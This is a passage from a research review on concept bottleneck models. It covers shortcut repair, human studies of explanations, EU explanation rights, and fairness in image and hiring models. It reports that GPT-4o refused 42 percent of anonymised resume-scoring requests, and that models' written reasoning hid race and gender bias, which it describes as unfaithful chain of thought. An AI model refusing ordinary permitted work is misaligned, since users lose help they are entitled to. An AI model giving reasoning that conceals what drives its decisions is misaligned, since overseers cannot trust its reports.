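The improvement on Waterbirds is large, but the results vary too much to show which version of the method is best. With the post-hoc model, CBDebug averaged 52 percent with a standard deviation of 16 points, so reweighting alone beating the full method by four points is little evidence that it works better. The six sessions also shared three trained models, so they are not six independent tests.

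Some of the variation may come from the users. When two people reviewed the same post-hoc model, their agreement averaged 51 percent for birds and 45 percent for cats and dogs. Agreement averaged 98 and 82 percent for the prototype networks, which showed image patches instead of words. People can easily see that a patch shows bamboo and not a bird, but they could reasonably disagree about a word like "lacelike".

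A developer who only wanted to recognize waterbirds on land would have gained more by switching models than by repairing the post-hoc model. The prototype network classified 72 percent of its worst group of birds correctly before any repair, a much higher share than the post-hoc model did after CBDebug. The two models use different underlying networks, so this does not show that prototypes are better than named concepts.

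### A language model in place of the users

Enouen and Galhotra repeated the experiment on post-hoc models with GPT-3.5-turbo choosing the concepts. Their prompt defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label only because of a bias in the data. The language model marked more concepts than the students had.

Deletion lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.8 to 2.5 percent, while CBDebug raised it to 58.3 percent, slightly better than with the students. On cats and dogs, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 84.5 to 87.5 percent. In a third task, telling blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7 to 51.3 percent, but average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 percent. The repaired model's most important concepts for dark hair still included strange ones, such as "granite", "mirror"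 and "house".

The fourth task was to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in images with distractions such as rulers and ink marks. The original model ranked only 39.3 percent of malignant and benign pairs in the right order, which is worse than chance. CBDebug raised this to 58.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points. This is a big improvement, but the repaired model is still too inaccurate to use for detecting cancer.

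### Known faults and unknown ones

The researchers chose these datasets because they already knew the shortcuts. In the instructions, they described a model that recognized wolves by the snow behind them and asked the students to look for similar mistakes. Enouen and Galhotra also added possible background concepts to the lists for the post-hoc models, so that there would be something to mark. The experiment therefore tests whether a repair works once somebody suspects the right kind of fault and the model has a concept for it.

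CBDebug also treats a marked concept as wrong for every class. But "snow" might be a poor reason to recognize a wolf and a good reason to recognize a ski slope, so a model that recognizes both would need a separate decision about snow for each class. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge this limitation.

A developer who does not know what is wrong with her model would struggle even to tell whether a repair had worked. She can compute worst-group accuracy only if someone has sorted the test images by background; otherwise she would see only average accuracy. If her test images contain the same shortcut as her training images, a successful repair can lower the average, as it did for hair color, and she might well undo it.

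### Repair without concepts

Other methods try to remove shortcuts without showing anyone a concept, and they are the fairest comparison for marking concepts as wrong. Enouen and Galhotra tried two on the prototype networks. Just Train Twice trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that the biased model performs poorly on.

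| Method | Worst group, birds | Worst group, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 ± 2.6 | 51.9 ± 1.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 75.4 ± 0.8 | 56.0 ± 1.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

CBDebug did best in both tasks. It beat Learning from Failure, which doesn't require anyone to review concepts, by four points for birds but only about one for cats and dogs, which is well within the variation. The researchers chose the settings of both comparison methods by average accuracy, to avoid using information about the groups, so those settings may not be the best for the worst group. They did not test either comparison method on the post-hoc models, where CBDebug's gains were largest.

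Methods that use group labels would be a harder comparison for CBDebug. CBDebug relies on concepts mainly to estimate which images have which background, and a person could instead label the backgrounds of some images directly. A few minutes of labeling might help more than a few minutes of marking concepts, but Enouen and Galhotra did not compare the two.

Delzer and Bender (2026) come closer to such a comparison in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They repaired ordinary networks whose training data contained, in most cases, only eight images of each rare group. One concept-based method computes a concept activation vector for the shortcut, then retrains the network with a penalty on its squared sensitivity in that direction. The other two methods, Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting, don't use concepts. Group DRO gives more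 weight to groups with large errors, and Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. All three methods received the correct group labels.

The concept-based penalty gave a higher worst-group accuracy than both alternatives in six of nine tests, but the ranking could change even within one dataset. In one version of a task with tissue images from different hospitals, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 9 percent to 69 percent, while Group DRO raised it to 54 percent. In a version with only one rare group, the penalty raised it from 42 percent to 55 percent, while Group DRO raised it to 76 percent. Deep Feature Reweighting did best on the one dataset where the smallest group had as many as 93 training images. Concepts may therefore help most when counterexamples are very scarce, though one dataset is weak evidence for that.

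Deep Feature Reweighting was also at a disadvantage, because it works best with images that the network has not trained on, and Delzer and Bender had none to spare. The most successful method overall used no named concepts. It generates altered images that change the network's prediction, uses a teacher to check whether the true label has changed too, and adds the misleading cases to the training data. Bender helped develop this method, and the teacher was another network, trained on balanced data. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) does use concepts to correct the data, and reports accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean data.

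Delzer and Bender also replaced the correct group labels with labels from a method that sorts images by their heat maps. In four of the nine tests, the method could not separate the groups well enough to allow a repair attempt. In some of the others, it separated them well enough only after researchers who knew what the shortcut was had tuned it extensively.

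## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A developer who finds a fault in a model can retrain it, but a dermatologist using the finished model has only its answer for her patient, perhaps with a list of the concepts behind it. Researchers usually call the benefit of such a list transparency, a word that covers several benefits, and an explanation can provide one of them without the others.

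### What transparency is supposed to achieve

The list could help the dermatologist understand the model well enough to predict its answer on a new image. It could increase her trust in the model, which researchers usually measure by asking users. It could help her rely on the model selectively, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. It could also help her diagnose more lesions correctly than she would with the model's label alone. People subject to a decision may also want to contest it.

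More trust can make decisions worse. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the model is right in a share p of cases. If a person follows a share a of its right answers and rejects a share r of its wrong ones, the person's accuracy is

p · a + (1 − p) · r.

If a model is right in 80 percent of cases, and a doctor follows 90 percent of its right answers and rejects half of its wrong ones, her accuracy is 72 + 10 = 82 percent. If an explanation convinces her to follow the model every time, her accuracy drops to 80 percent, even though she trusts the model more and agrees with it more often. If the explanation instead helps her reject 70 percent of the wrong answers, and she still follows 90 percent of the right ones, her accuracy rises to 86 percent.

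### How many concepts a person can use

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people understand a model in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They showed 125 online workers photographs of places and asked which of four kinds of place, such as a bedroom, the model had recognized. Three groups ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts they saw in each photograph, and a program used the ticks and the explanation's weights to compute a score for each kind of place. A fourth group saw no concepts, only example photographs that the model had assigned to each kind of place.

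| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Model's answer predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The researchers chose photographs for which ticking the correct concepts would always lead to the model's answer. Participants given concepts still got more than a third of the answers wrong, because they overlooked concepts or ticked ones that the dataset did not list. They did slightly better than the group given examples, but individual scores varied so much (standard deviations of 22 to 30 points) that the difference means little.

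Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mostly because of what participants said they wanted. When participants had to weigh simpler explanations against more accurate ones, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 percent chose 64. Nobody had to tick more than 32 concepts, and participants predicted about as well with 32 as with 8, so the experiment does not show that explanations stop working at 32. However, participants already missed more concepts at 16. Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112 attributes, far more than most of these participants would have wanted to read.

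People can also understand every word of an explanation and still learn little about the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same classifier twice, using two different collections of images with labeled concepts. The main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection, but "plaything" and "road" with the other. For a cornfield, "dog" was an important concept with only one of the collections. Part of what a reader learned was therefore about the images the analyst happened to have.

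### Suspicious emails and two kinds of sparrow

Bogani and colleagues tested whether concepts help people decide. They recruited participants online in the UK and analyzed the answers of 705. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 classified sparrows as one of two species. Each participant classified ten items. The concept bottleneck models used six concepts each, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Some participants could change a concept by clicking on it.

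The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten. Participants got no feedback on their answers, but the five most accurate people in each condition won £5.

| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three groups with support did significantly better than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from one another. Most of the benefit came from seeing the label, and the extra two points with concepts could be due to chance.

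For sparrows, the two groups with concepts did significantly better than the unaided group. The label-only group, at 79 percent, did not differ significantly from the unaided group or from the groups with concepts, which scored three and four points higher, so this result does not show that concepts are better than labels alone.

The best evidence that concepts help people rely on a model selectively comes from the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw concepts they could not change classified 68 percent of these emails correctly, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the label. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The result is less convincing because the group that could change the concepts saw the same information and did not do significantly better than the label-only group. The gain in overall accuracy is also small.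 The model got two emails in ten wrong, so a 13-point improvement on those emails adds 2.6 points overall. Outside the experiment, the phishing model was right on 92 percent of test emails, so the same effect would add only about one point.

The sparrows do not show the same pattern. When the model was right, unaided participants correctly identified 74 percent of the birds, the label-only group 85 percent, and the groups with concepts 90 and 89 percent. These figures and the overall averages imply that when the model was wrong, unaided people identified about 70 percent correctly, people with only the label about 55 percent, and people with fixed concepts about 50 percent. People who could change the concepts reached 60 percent. The first three figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, and none of these differences was significant. Still, the results give no sign that merely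 seeing the concepts helped people notice a misidentified sparrow.

### The people who never clicked

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the sparrow task). The rest mostly changed concepts that the model had wrong. In the sparrow task, participants changed 33 percent of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5 percent of those it had right. In the email task, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. The email concepts were harder to judge. When two of the researchers labeled the items, they agreed on 90 percent of the sparrow concepts but only 74 percent of the email concepts.

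Participants were right on 88 percent of the sparrows for which they had changed a concept and 79 percent of the others. For emails, accuracy was about the same whether or not they had changed one (82 and 83 percent).

In the sparrow task, the group with interactive concepts averaged 83 percent. When Bogani and colleagues left out the 30 people in that group who had never changed a concept, the average rose to 86 percent, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79 percent (p = 0.049). This is their main evidence that interactive concepts are better than a plain label.

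Leaving out the 30 people who did not change concepts makes the comparison unfair. Participants were randomly assigned the ability to change concepts, but they chose whether to use it. Those who did may have been more careful people who would also have done better with only a label. The label-only group still included its less careful members, because nothing in that condition identified them. The 30 people left out must have averaged about 77 percent, slightly less than the label-only group.

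Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it explains the whole gain, because excluding the same kind of participant from the email task brought no comparable improvement. This partly supports their view, but care may help more with unfamiliar birds than with emails. The fair comparison is still between everyone who could change concepts and everyone who saw only the label, and that difference was not significant.

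A different kind of selection may have made the concepts look less useful than they were. In the sparrow task, the researchers excluded 196 of the 551 recruits for failing an attention check. Of those excluded, 130 were in the unaided group and only nine were in the group with interactive concepts, so the people who remained in the unaided group may have been unusually attentive.

Concepts did not increase trust. Participants who had changed at least one concept were less likely than the label-only group to think that the system could do better than a novice. Slightly lower trust is reasonable for a model that is wrong one time in five. Bogani and colleagues also found signs that wrong concepts can make people reject a correct label. Participants who could only look at the concepts tended to reject correct labels more often when more of the concepts were wrong, while those who could change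 the concepts did not. The two groups differed significantly, but the trend within each was too weak to be sure of.

The researchers also made the emails less realistic by removing the senders' addresses, since a suspicious address reveals many frauds and the model had no concept for it. People who can see the address may find the concepts even less useful.

### Agreement and accuracy in two smaller studies

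In a blackjack study, Furby and colleagues measured how often players agreed with a concept model and how often they chose the right move, as defined by a standard strategy guide. The concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Half of the players had a model that recommended the right move 99 percent of the time in tests, and the others had one that did so 81 percent of the time.

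Concepts helped here if we compare only the groups that could not change them. With the better model, players who saw only its recommendation made the right move 84.6 percent of the time, and those who also saw concepts did so 91.0 percent of the time. With the worse model, the figures were 78.1 and 81.4 percent. The combined improvement was significant in a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement (p = 0.042), but the usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Each group had only 13 players.

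Players who intervened by changing concepts were not significantly more accurate than players who did not, but they agreed with the model more often (87 percent of cases compared with 77 percent). The increase is partly due to how Furby and colleagues counted agreement. They counted a player as agreeing if the move matched any recommendation the model had made, before or after a change. A player who wanted to take no more cards could therefore change the concepts until the model recommended it, and this would count as agreement. If only the model's first recommendation is counted, players who changed concepts agreed with it 76.7 percent of the time, about as often as the other players.

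The 12 dermatology experts in the other study each diagnosed ten photographs of melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. They agreed with the model's first answer in 66 percent of cases where they changed concepts, compared with 82 percent where they changed nothing. The model was right on 70 percent of these photographs, so Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helped the experts trust it about as much as it deserved. But a doctor can agree with a model on 70 percent of images and still agree with it on images it got wrong. The experts may also have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

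Experts who changed concepts diagnosed 78.6 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 78.0 percent for those who did not. No expert worked unaided or with only the label, so the study cannot show whether the concepts, or even the model, helped them.

Accurate concepts do not guarantee accurate diagnoses. On its test images, the skin model got 88 percent of diagnoses right, about the same as for concepts, but in the study it got only 70 percent of diagnoses right. The experts' changes mostly left the concepts at least as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses generally did not improve, and some got worse. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. In Koh and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, correct concepts had clearly improved the predictions. Furby and colleagues think that their model weighted the concepts differently than the doctors would have. If so, a doctor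 who corrects a concept can make the model's diagnosis worse.

The players' ratings of the explanations did not reliably indicate whether the explanations helped them. On a scale from 0 to 1, players with the better model rated its explanations 0.78 when they had seen concepts and 0.74 when they had seen no explanation.

Concepts might also be useful for teaching. Bogani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people played two games alone, before and after a stage in which some of them saw concept explanations. Those who saw the explanations improved more, although there were only 15 people in each condition. Such improvement would be a lasting benefit for a trainee, but experiments that measure only decisions made with the model would not detect it.

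### Clinicians diagnosing melanoma

A larger study of doctors did include a label-only condition. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians tried to tell melanomas from ordinary moles in three rounds. They worked alone in the first round, saw the model's diagnosis in the second, and saw both the diagnosis and an explanation in the third.

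The model looked for signs that dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge of a lesion, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. It was therefore much like a concept bottleneck model with a very simple label predictor. The explanation named the signs and outlined them on the image.

Clinicians' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, was 66.2 percent when they worked alone, 72.3 percent when they saw the model's diagnosis, and 73.2 percent when they also saw its explanation. Only the first increase was significant. However, adding the explanation raised clinicians' trust in the model by 17.5 percent and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 percent.

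The explanations also didn't help clinicians notice when the model was wrong. Clinicians agreed with 63 percent of its wrong diagnoses when they saw only the diagnosis and 68 percent when they also saw the explanation, an increase that could be due to chance. In the last round, they could also see how sure the model was of each diagnosis, but they trusted its uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones.

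The signs of melanoma may be too hard to agree on for this kind of explanation to work well. In the first round, the clinicians explained their own diagnoses by choosing from the same list of signs. Chanda and colleagues measured how much the signs chosen for the same lesion overlapped, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The average overlap was 0.28 between two clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the model, so the model agreed with clinicians about as poorly as they agreed with each other.

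A follow-up had a more favorable result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each. Their accuracy was 79.9 percent when they saw only the model's diagnosis and 82.7 percent when they also saw its explanation, a significant difference (p = 0.013). The average gain was a little less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

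The researchers suggest several reasons why explanations helped this time. The model was more accurate, the doctors did not have to rate their trust and confidence, and the explanation contained only the sign the model predicted with the most certainty. In the earlier study, it contained every sign the model found, including doubtful ones. A benefit from shorter explanations would fit Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that people recognize fewer concepts when the list is longer.

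The doctors may also have improved because they were seeing the images again. All of them first diagnosed the images with only the label, then at least two weeks later diagnosed the same images in the same order with explanations. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors remember medical images poorly, but most of it concerns radiologists. They could have tested this by showing half the dermatologists the explanations first, or by showing some only the label both times.

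Even if the improvement is real, it may have little to do with understanding the model. To make the new version more accurate, the researchers had given it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs. The diagnosis no longer depended on which signs the model reported, so those signs may not have been the reason for it. Pointing out a relevant sign may simply help a doctor as a colleague's remark would. That help would be useful, but it would not be a reason to make every prediction pass through a concept layer.

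The two studies also had different results on who benefits. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience examining lesions under magnification gained slightly more from the explanations. In the 2025 study, there was no link between benefit and years of experience. The studies used different measures of experience, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

Evidence from other branches of medicine is limited. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical images. They excluded another 90 papers because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. Several of the studies linked concepts and example images to both better performance and better opinions of the system, whereas heat maps more often improved only opinions. Ud Din and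 colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, and because the studies used different tasks and designs, they cannot show that concepts were the reason for the better results.

### Contesting a decision

All these participants could overrule the model. A loan applicant whom a model has helped to reject has to persuade somebody at the bank.

EU law gives people like her two rights to an explanation. One comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, and covers automated decisions with serious effects. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, after a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract for ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that such a person must get a concise and intelligible account of how the system actually used their data to reach the result.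 A complicated formula is not enough, and neither is a description of every step. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

The right under the regulation belongs to the person the decision concerns, not to the doctor, and a diagnosis that a doctor makes with some help from a model is usually not an automated decision. Chanda and colleagues therefore overstated the regulation when they wrote in their 2024 paper that it requires all algorithm-based decisions to be interpretable by the end user.

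Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that are only partly automated. When an organization uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision, a person can ask it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect that person, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment. Most medical devices fall under a different part of the Act, so Article 86 would rarely help a patient who doubts a melanoma diagnosis.

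Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so it is unclear whether people can already use it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

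A concept layer seems well suited to the kind of explanation the court suggested. The bank could change one score, recompute the decision and tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if her score for "stable income" had been 0.7 instead of 0.4. But this describes a change in the score, not in the data about her. To contest the decision, she has to know which entry in her file led to the 0.4, and the explanation doesn't show how the concept detector got from her file to that score. Leakage could also hide the real reason for the refusal.

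Explanations computed after the fact can also vary with the images used to produce them. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same classifier using different sets of images and got different concepts. Two analysts could therefore give the applicant honest accounts of the same decision that name different main elements.

No experiment seems to have tested whether concept explanations help people contest a decision. In the studies by Bogani and colleagues and Furby and colleagues, and in both melanoma studies, participants made decisions about emails, birds, cards or skin lesions, but none of them challenged a decision made about themselves.

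A study that Furby and colleagues describe comes a little closer. People edited the concepts that a system used to recommend documents to them, and the recommendations became 20 to 47 percent more accurate. These people presumably knew better than the system what they wanted to read. A loan applicant also knows some things better than the bank, such as how long she has lived at her address. But the readers could change a score without proof, and a bank has good reason to ask for it.

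## Whether a concept layer makes a model fairer

A loan applicant can contest a decision only after the bank has made it, so she would be better off if the decision were fair in the first place. A concept layer might help because the label predictor receives a list of concepts instead of a photograph or an application, which should hide details such as a face or a name. A developer can also read the list and remove concepts that stand in for gender or race.

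Each part of this argument can fail. If most people wearing aprons in the training photographs are women, "apron" can stand in for gender even when every face is hidden. The developer may overlook a concept that nobody associates with gender. And removing a concept may achieve little if others carry the same information.

### How to compute bias amplification

One way to test the argument is to measure how much a model's predictions reveal about gender. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained a second network, called an attacker, to guess from a model's predictions whether the person in a photograph was a man or a woman. The true labels also reveal gender if, for example, more women than men are cooking. The researchers therefore added random errors to the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, and measured how well an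 attacker could guess gender from those. Bias amplification is the difference:

Δ = (correct guesses from the model's predictions) − (correct guesses from equally inaccurate labels).

In an invented example, photographs show 100 women and 100 men, each either cooking or repairing something. Sixty of the women and 40 of the men are cooking. A model labels the activity correctly in 80 percent of the photographs. If its errors were random, guessing each person's gender from its labels, "woman" for cooking and "man" for repairing, would be right 56 percent of the time. Instead, the model labels 20 of the men who are cooking as repairing, and 20 of the women who are repairing as cooking. The same guesses are right 80 percent of the time, so bias amplification is 24 points.

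A second model also labels 80 percent of the photographs correctly, but all its errors are on women. It mislabels 24 of the 60 who are cooking and 16 of the 40 who are repairing. The gender guesses are then right for 52 women and 60 men, or 56 percent, so bias amplification is zero. Yet this model mislabels 40 percent of the women and none of the men, while the first mislabels 20 percent of each. Bias amplification detects stereotyped predictions but can miss unequal error rates.

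The measure has other weaknesses. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, point out that it cannot distinguish gender's influence on the predicted action from the action's influence on the predicted gender, and that its result can depend on the choice of attacker. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) recommends confidence intervals because a model's fairness can change from one training run to the next.

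### Hiding an attribute and leaving its proxies

"Fairness through unawareness" means that a model makes decisions without access to a sensitive attribute. The old objection is that other features still reveal the attribute. Wang and colleagues tested this on imSitu, a collection of photographs labeled with actions. An ordinary network had a bias amplification of 20.5 points, and blacking out faces reduced it only to 19.8. Blacking out the whole person reduced it to 10.1 but also made the network much less accurate.

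Balancing the data did not help either. When men and women performed each action equally often in the training photographs, bias amplification was 21.6 points. The researchers suggest that unlabeled details cause this. For example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men, a network may treat children as a sign of cooking and label too many women as cooking.

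Resumes also contain proxies for ethnicity and gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 resumes without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 versions that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The language models they tested could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. In hiring decisions, the 18 models tended to favor resumes with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The researchers chose stereotypical details, so a typical resume probably reveals less.

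### Recognizing 200 actions

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a concept layer makes an image classifier fairer. The study used 20,792 imSitu photographs of people performing 200 actions. Men and women appeared about equally often overall, but within each action the more common gender made up 62 percent of the people on average.

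Their concept model was label-free. GPT-3 generated a list of 1,976 concepts, mostly objects and places such as "kettle" and "beach", and CLIP scored each photograph on them. The black-box model predicted the action directly from CLIP's internal description of the photograph. The researchers also tried a filtered concept model, which kept only the highest concept scores for each photograph and set the rest to zero.

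They then trained all three models again with an adversary, a network that tries to guess gender from the model's output. The model learns to minimize

label error − λ · (adversary's error),

so it does better when the adversary does worse. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much this matters.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | Accuracy with adversary | Bias amplification with adversary |
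|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 44.10% | 8.68% | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Concept model | 41.51% | 8.19% | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Filtered concept model | 43.35% | 7.84% | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The ordinary concept model, without the adversary, reduced bias amplification by only half a point and lost 2.6 points of accuracy. CLIP alone, with no training on these photographs, amplified bias less (7.12 percent) but was only 31 percent accurate.

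Tong and colleagues blame leakage for the small improvement. For one photograph of a person frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", but when they used only the top 25, the prediction changed to "cooking". The other 307 contributions were each small, but they added up to about as much as the top eight, and a person reading only the top of the list would have missed them.

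The biased concepts were also hard to identify. When the researchers trained the same kind of model to predict gender, the concepts with the largest weights for men included "a necktie" and "a football", but also "clay" and "a mat". For women, they included "a blouse" and "a nurse", but also "a goal" and "a mixer". A developer would probably delete "necktie" and "blouse" but overlook "clay". She might hesitate to delete "nurse" because it can help the model recognize some actions.

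Deleting a list of biased concepts and retraining the model did not reduce bias amplification. The researchers suspect that the model learned to get the same information from the remaining concepts. This fits Tapli and colleagues' finding that the choice of concepts makes little difference to what such models can compute.

The researchers then kept the old model and set the concepts' scores to zero at test time. Zeroing the 50 concepts that best predicted gender reduced bias amplification by 0.5 points, and zeroing 46 that a language model had rated as biased reduced it by 0.3 points. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points.

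### Where the 28 percent comes from

Tong and colleagues report that their best model reduces bias amplification by 28 percent, from 8.68 to 6.29. About three fifths of that reduction did not require concepts, since the adversary alone lowered the black box's bias amplification to 7.21. Adding the filtered concept layer lowered it by another 0.92 points, at almost the same accuracy.

The filter seems to matter more than the concepts do. With the adversary in place, the ordinary concept model was 2.8 points less accurate than the black box and had only 0.34 points less bias amplification. A difference that small could be due to chance. Tong and colleagues averaged five runs but don't report the spread, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments on imSitu, the guessing accuracies used to calculate bias amplification had margins of 0.2 to 0.7 points.

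The filtered model is also less readable than its use of concepts suggests. Its accuracy was 37.5 percent with 30 concepts per photograph, so the version that reached 43.35 percent must have used many more. It approached the black box's accuracy at 1,000 concepts. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, most people wanted to read no more than 32 concepts.

A stronger adversary might have reduced the black box's bias amplification more. Wang and colleagues used theirs to train a whole ordinary network, and bias amplification fell from 20.5 to 6.6 points, or by 68 percent. Tong and colleagues used theirs to train only the layer after CLIP's image description. The figures are not directly comparable, because one attacker was given the network's raw scores and the other only its chosen labels. Still, a developer who cares mainly about bias amplification would want to try the stronger version before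 adding a concept layer.

Concepts do let the developer see what the adversary changed. For "frying", concepts closely tied to frying contributed more, while "a kitchen timer", which also suggests cooking, contributed less. But some of the largest changes in weight involved concepts unrelated to frying, so the developer could only partly interpret the changes.

### When experts choose the concepts

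The strongest evidence for a concept layer comes from university admissions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, worked with the staff of a master's program in public policy to list 396 criteria, covering topics such as grades, work experience and referees' comments. Language models scored 1,112 real applications on these criteria, and a linear model predicted each applicant's admissions score from the results. This method is much like a concept bottleneck model, except that experts chose the concepts for a decision they make themselves.

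The researchers wanted to know whether a model would copy biased decisions. They treated the real admissions scores, which run from 4 to 20, as correct, then created biased scores by adding an average of b points for men and subtracting b for women. To measure a model's bias, they rewrote each application with male and female names, pronouns and other cues, and compared the two predictions. In theory, the gap should be

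bias = baseline + 2b · d,

where d is how much more likely the applicant is to be a man, judging from the model's inputs, when the cues are male. For a black-box description of the applications, the baseline was −0.64 and d was 0.91. With b = 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 1.82 = 1.18 points in favor of the male version.

The formula shows why hiding gender can work. If the inputs reveal nothing about gender, d is zero and the added bias has no effect. The researchers tested how well a model could tell women from men, on a scale where 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect. The score was 99.6 percent with the black-box descriptions. Removing names, pronouns and similar cues lowered it only to 81.3 percent, while using the 396 criteria instead lowered it to 61.7 percent.

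The model based on the criteria had almost no bias at any value of b. If a school admitted the top 20 percent of applicants by predicted score, using this model would also give it the most gender-balanced class and the best class by the original scores. With b = 2.5, a school using the black-box model would admit almost no women.

This worked partly because admissions officers already scored applicants on much the same criteria, so the list left out little that mattered. GPT-3's concepts for the imSitu photographs had no such connection to how people had labeled the photographs.

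A list of criteria chosen by experts cannot stop a model from giving a legitimate criterion the wrong weight. In another simulation, the researchers gave extra points to applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. Changing an applicant's apparent gender still made no difference to the criteria-based model. But the quality of the admitted class declined as the extra points increased, because the model had access to each applicant's major and learned to favor those fields.

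### Removing race and gender from hiring models

A language model that screens resumes usually has no concept layer, but researchers can look for a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to race or gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried this with real resumes from IT workers in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They changed only the names, to suggest that the applicant was Black or White and male or female, and asked the model whether to offer an interview.

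All the prompts included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In a simple setting, these instructions kept the gap in interview rates close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, location and culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favoring Black over White applicants and female over male applicants. Asking commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in one test, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

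For four models whose internals they could edit, Karvonen and Marks found the directions from a separate set of invented cases. They averaged the model's activity for each group, took the difference between the averages, and adjusted it for how much each part of the activity normally varies. If u is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, the edit changes the activity v to

v′ = v − (v · u − m)u,

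where m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 2 and 4, for example, an applicant at 4.5 moves to 3, and so does everyone else. Everything at right angles to u stays the same. The edit applies at every layer and every word.

The gaps always fell below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the resumes had no names but mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black or mostly White college. On a general knowledge test, three of the models lost about 1 point or less, and the fourth lost 3.7.

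A reader of *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought* asked whether training the models on the same data would have worked as well, which Karvonen had not tested. Another objected that the prompts contained little about the job, while realistic ones would mostly describe it, and Karvonen agreed this was a fair point. Karvonen also called race and gender an unusually good fit for the method because developers know in advance what the model should ignore.

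Removing the name from a resume can be a simpler alternative. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on resumes in a Japanese format. Female names raised scores by an average of 0.16 on a 10-point scale. An instruction to ignore gender barely helped. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but it also led GPT-4o to refuse to answer 42 percent of the time.

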